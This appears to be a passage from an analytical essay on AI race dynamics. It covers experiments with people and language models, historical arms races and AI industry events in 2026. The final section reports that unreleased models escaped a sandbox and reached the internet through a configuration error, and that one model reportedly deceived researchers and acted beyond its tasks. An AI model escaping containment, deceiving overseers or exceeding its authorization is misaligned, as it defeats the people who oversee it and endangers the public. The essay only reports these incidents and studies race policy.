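The experiment doesn't test the central claim of the race models. Every volunteer had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. A treatment in which people developed the technology alone would help measure this. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game also has no hazard externality. The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were members of the public rather than people who run laboratories.

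### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models each played the same game in 30 races against a copy of themselves. The table gives the percentage of unsafe moves for the five models with published rates at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

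| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99 | 98 | 2 |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22 percent of the time over the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people.

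Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Both choices were better for the pair, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only when the maximum risk is below about 13 percent. But two copies of a model with the same instructions will often make the same choice, which probably makes it easier for both to choose safety than it is for strangers.

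GPT-5.4-nano played differently from people, even though its results in the table are the closest to theirs. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For two of the Gemini models, the level of risk mattered most.

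People also varied more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people used every one. All of Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, both starting with a round in which each player is safe. A group of identical models would therefore be a poor substitute for a group of human decision-makers, even if its average behavior matched theirs.

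One sentence in a language model's instructions could outweigh everything else that affected its play. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Measured risk attitude had no such effect among people, but the two results aren't comparable, because people brought that trait with them, while the description given to the models was close to an order.

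It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its play also depended on how the moves were labeled. The story told around the game affected how often Qwen chose the unsafe move when the letter P stood for the safe move, but not when Q did.

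Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies, 180 races in total. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady rise in danger that most race models predict as the number of companies grows.

This isn't a clean test of group size, though, because the companies divide a market of fixed value. If all the companies are safe, each earns a third of a point per round when there are three and loses a fifth of a point when there are five. Larger groups therefore had a stronger reason to be unsafe, apart from any effect of having more rivals. GPT-5.4-nano's rate jumped from about 55 percent with two companies to 84 percent with three, but Pham and colleagues did not run the two-company races under matching conditions.

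### Four historical races

Laboratory games can vary one condition at a time but lack the real stakes of historical cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory of information and risk with four such cases, one for each combination of secrecy and distance from a capable leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South African nuclear program: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
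| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might have given up the race if the Soviets had proved the lead they claimed.

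The Soviet Union proved its abilities in space by launching the satellite Sputnik I in October 1957. The United States, which had not been hurrying, sped up its own program and reached orbit four months later. In the theory, rivals cut corners when the gap between them is small and visible, as it was here.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret, which avoided a race with its rivals. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind, and accept help with civilian technology instead of racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute exceptions such as North Korea to high enmity.

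These cases show that the effects in the theory are plausible, but they can't be used to test it, because the outcomes were known before anyone chose the cases. Suppose secrecy and distance had no influence, and half the races of every kind were dangerous. Someone who could choose from five races for each cell of the table would still find a matching example for all four cells 88 percent of the time.

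Some of the cases also fit their cells poorly. The United States wrongly believed that it was behind in the missile race, but in the model, states with private information are uncertain about their rivals, not systematically wrong. After 1961, the Americans knew that they were well ahead, yet they did not relax as a leader with a known lead does in the model, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. It is also hard to see why South Africa counts as close to a capable leader when both superpowers already had large nuclear arsenals.

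Another problem is that the historical cases mostly show how fast states built, or whether they raced at all, while risk in the model comes from too few precautions. A country can build missiles quickly and still handle them carefully, so we would need evidence about safety tests, accidents and ignored warnings.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the making of the first atomic bomb as a sign that states accept more danger when a lead becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the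 war by 1942, which increased both enmity and the harm it would suffer from losing.

A fairer test would start with a list of technology races chosen without regard to how they ended. Different people would then judge how much each side knew, how large the gap was and how many precautions each side took, so that no judgment could influence another. Races that contradict the theory would stay in the sample and count against it.

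### The AI industry in 2026

Employees of AI companies have provided more recent, though looser, evidence. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

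Some companies slowed down anyway. In August, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

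OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave the milder explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, days before its rival Anthropic went public.

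Calls for a shared slowdown grew over the same months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject on September 12, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In a second essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next large model from November to January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay, that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) notes that by December 2, two months after the voluntary White House Accord, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

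Several game-theoretic models can explain OpenAI's pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down when the hazard is high enough. The pauses are compatible even with Tan's suicide region, because an AI system's escape from a sandbox could be the kind of warning shot that makes a developer doubt its own methods. But even without a rival or a shared danger, OpenAI might have held back a system that exceeds its permissions, because such a system is a bad product and could get the company sued.

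A laboratory could pause for six weeks, as Anthropic did, while still racing, so the delay is limited evidence of restraint even though no accident forced it. In Gan's calibration with three equal laboratories, arriving six weeks late lowers a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33 to 31 percent, and at racing speed the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for most of that loss. Gan's common rule would add more than four years of delay.

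The appeals for regulation fit models in which every firm would be better off if all slowed down. Amodei's proposals include placing outside evaluators in each company and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The evaluators match Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for secret racing, and the wait would be the kind of common speed limit that Gan finds the accord lacks.

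It's harder to tell whether the firms think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Amodei's remark that only a law can ensure universal compliance fits both, because a law would prevent cheating in a prisoner's dilemma and create trust in a stag hunt.

The firms may have other motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford to comply with new rules and small ones can't. On that view, the plan would help large laboratories win the race without ending it. The share sales add pressure against slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit, competition with China and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

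Companies may also copy one another, much as players do in the evolutionary models. Amodei says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that recruits may exaggerate such reasons to please their new employer, and that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence.

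The models differ most clearly in what a rival does when one laboratory slows down. The rival deploys at once in Tan's comparison, ignores a small slowdown in Gan's main scenario, and eventually slows down too under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Outsiders can't see how fast the other laboratories' research moved while OpenAI's training was on hold, and the September pause lasted less than a month. Even with that information, it would be hard to tell which model fits, because laboratories that slowed down together might have been reacting to the same incidents, which they all heard about at about the same time, and not to one another.
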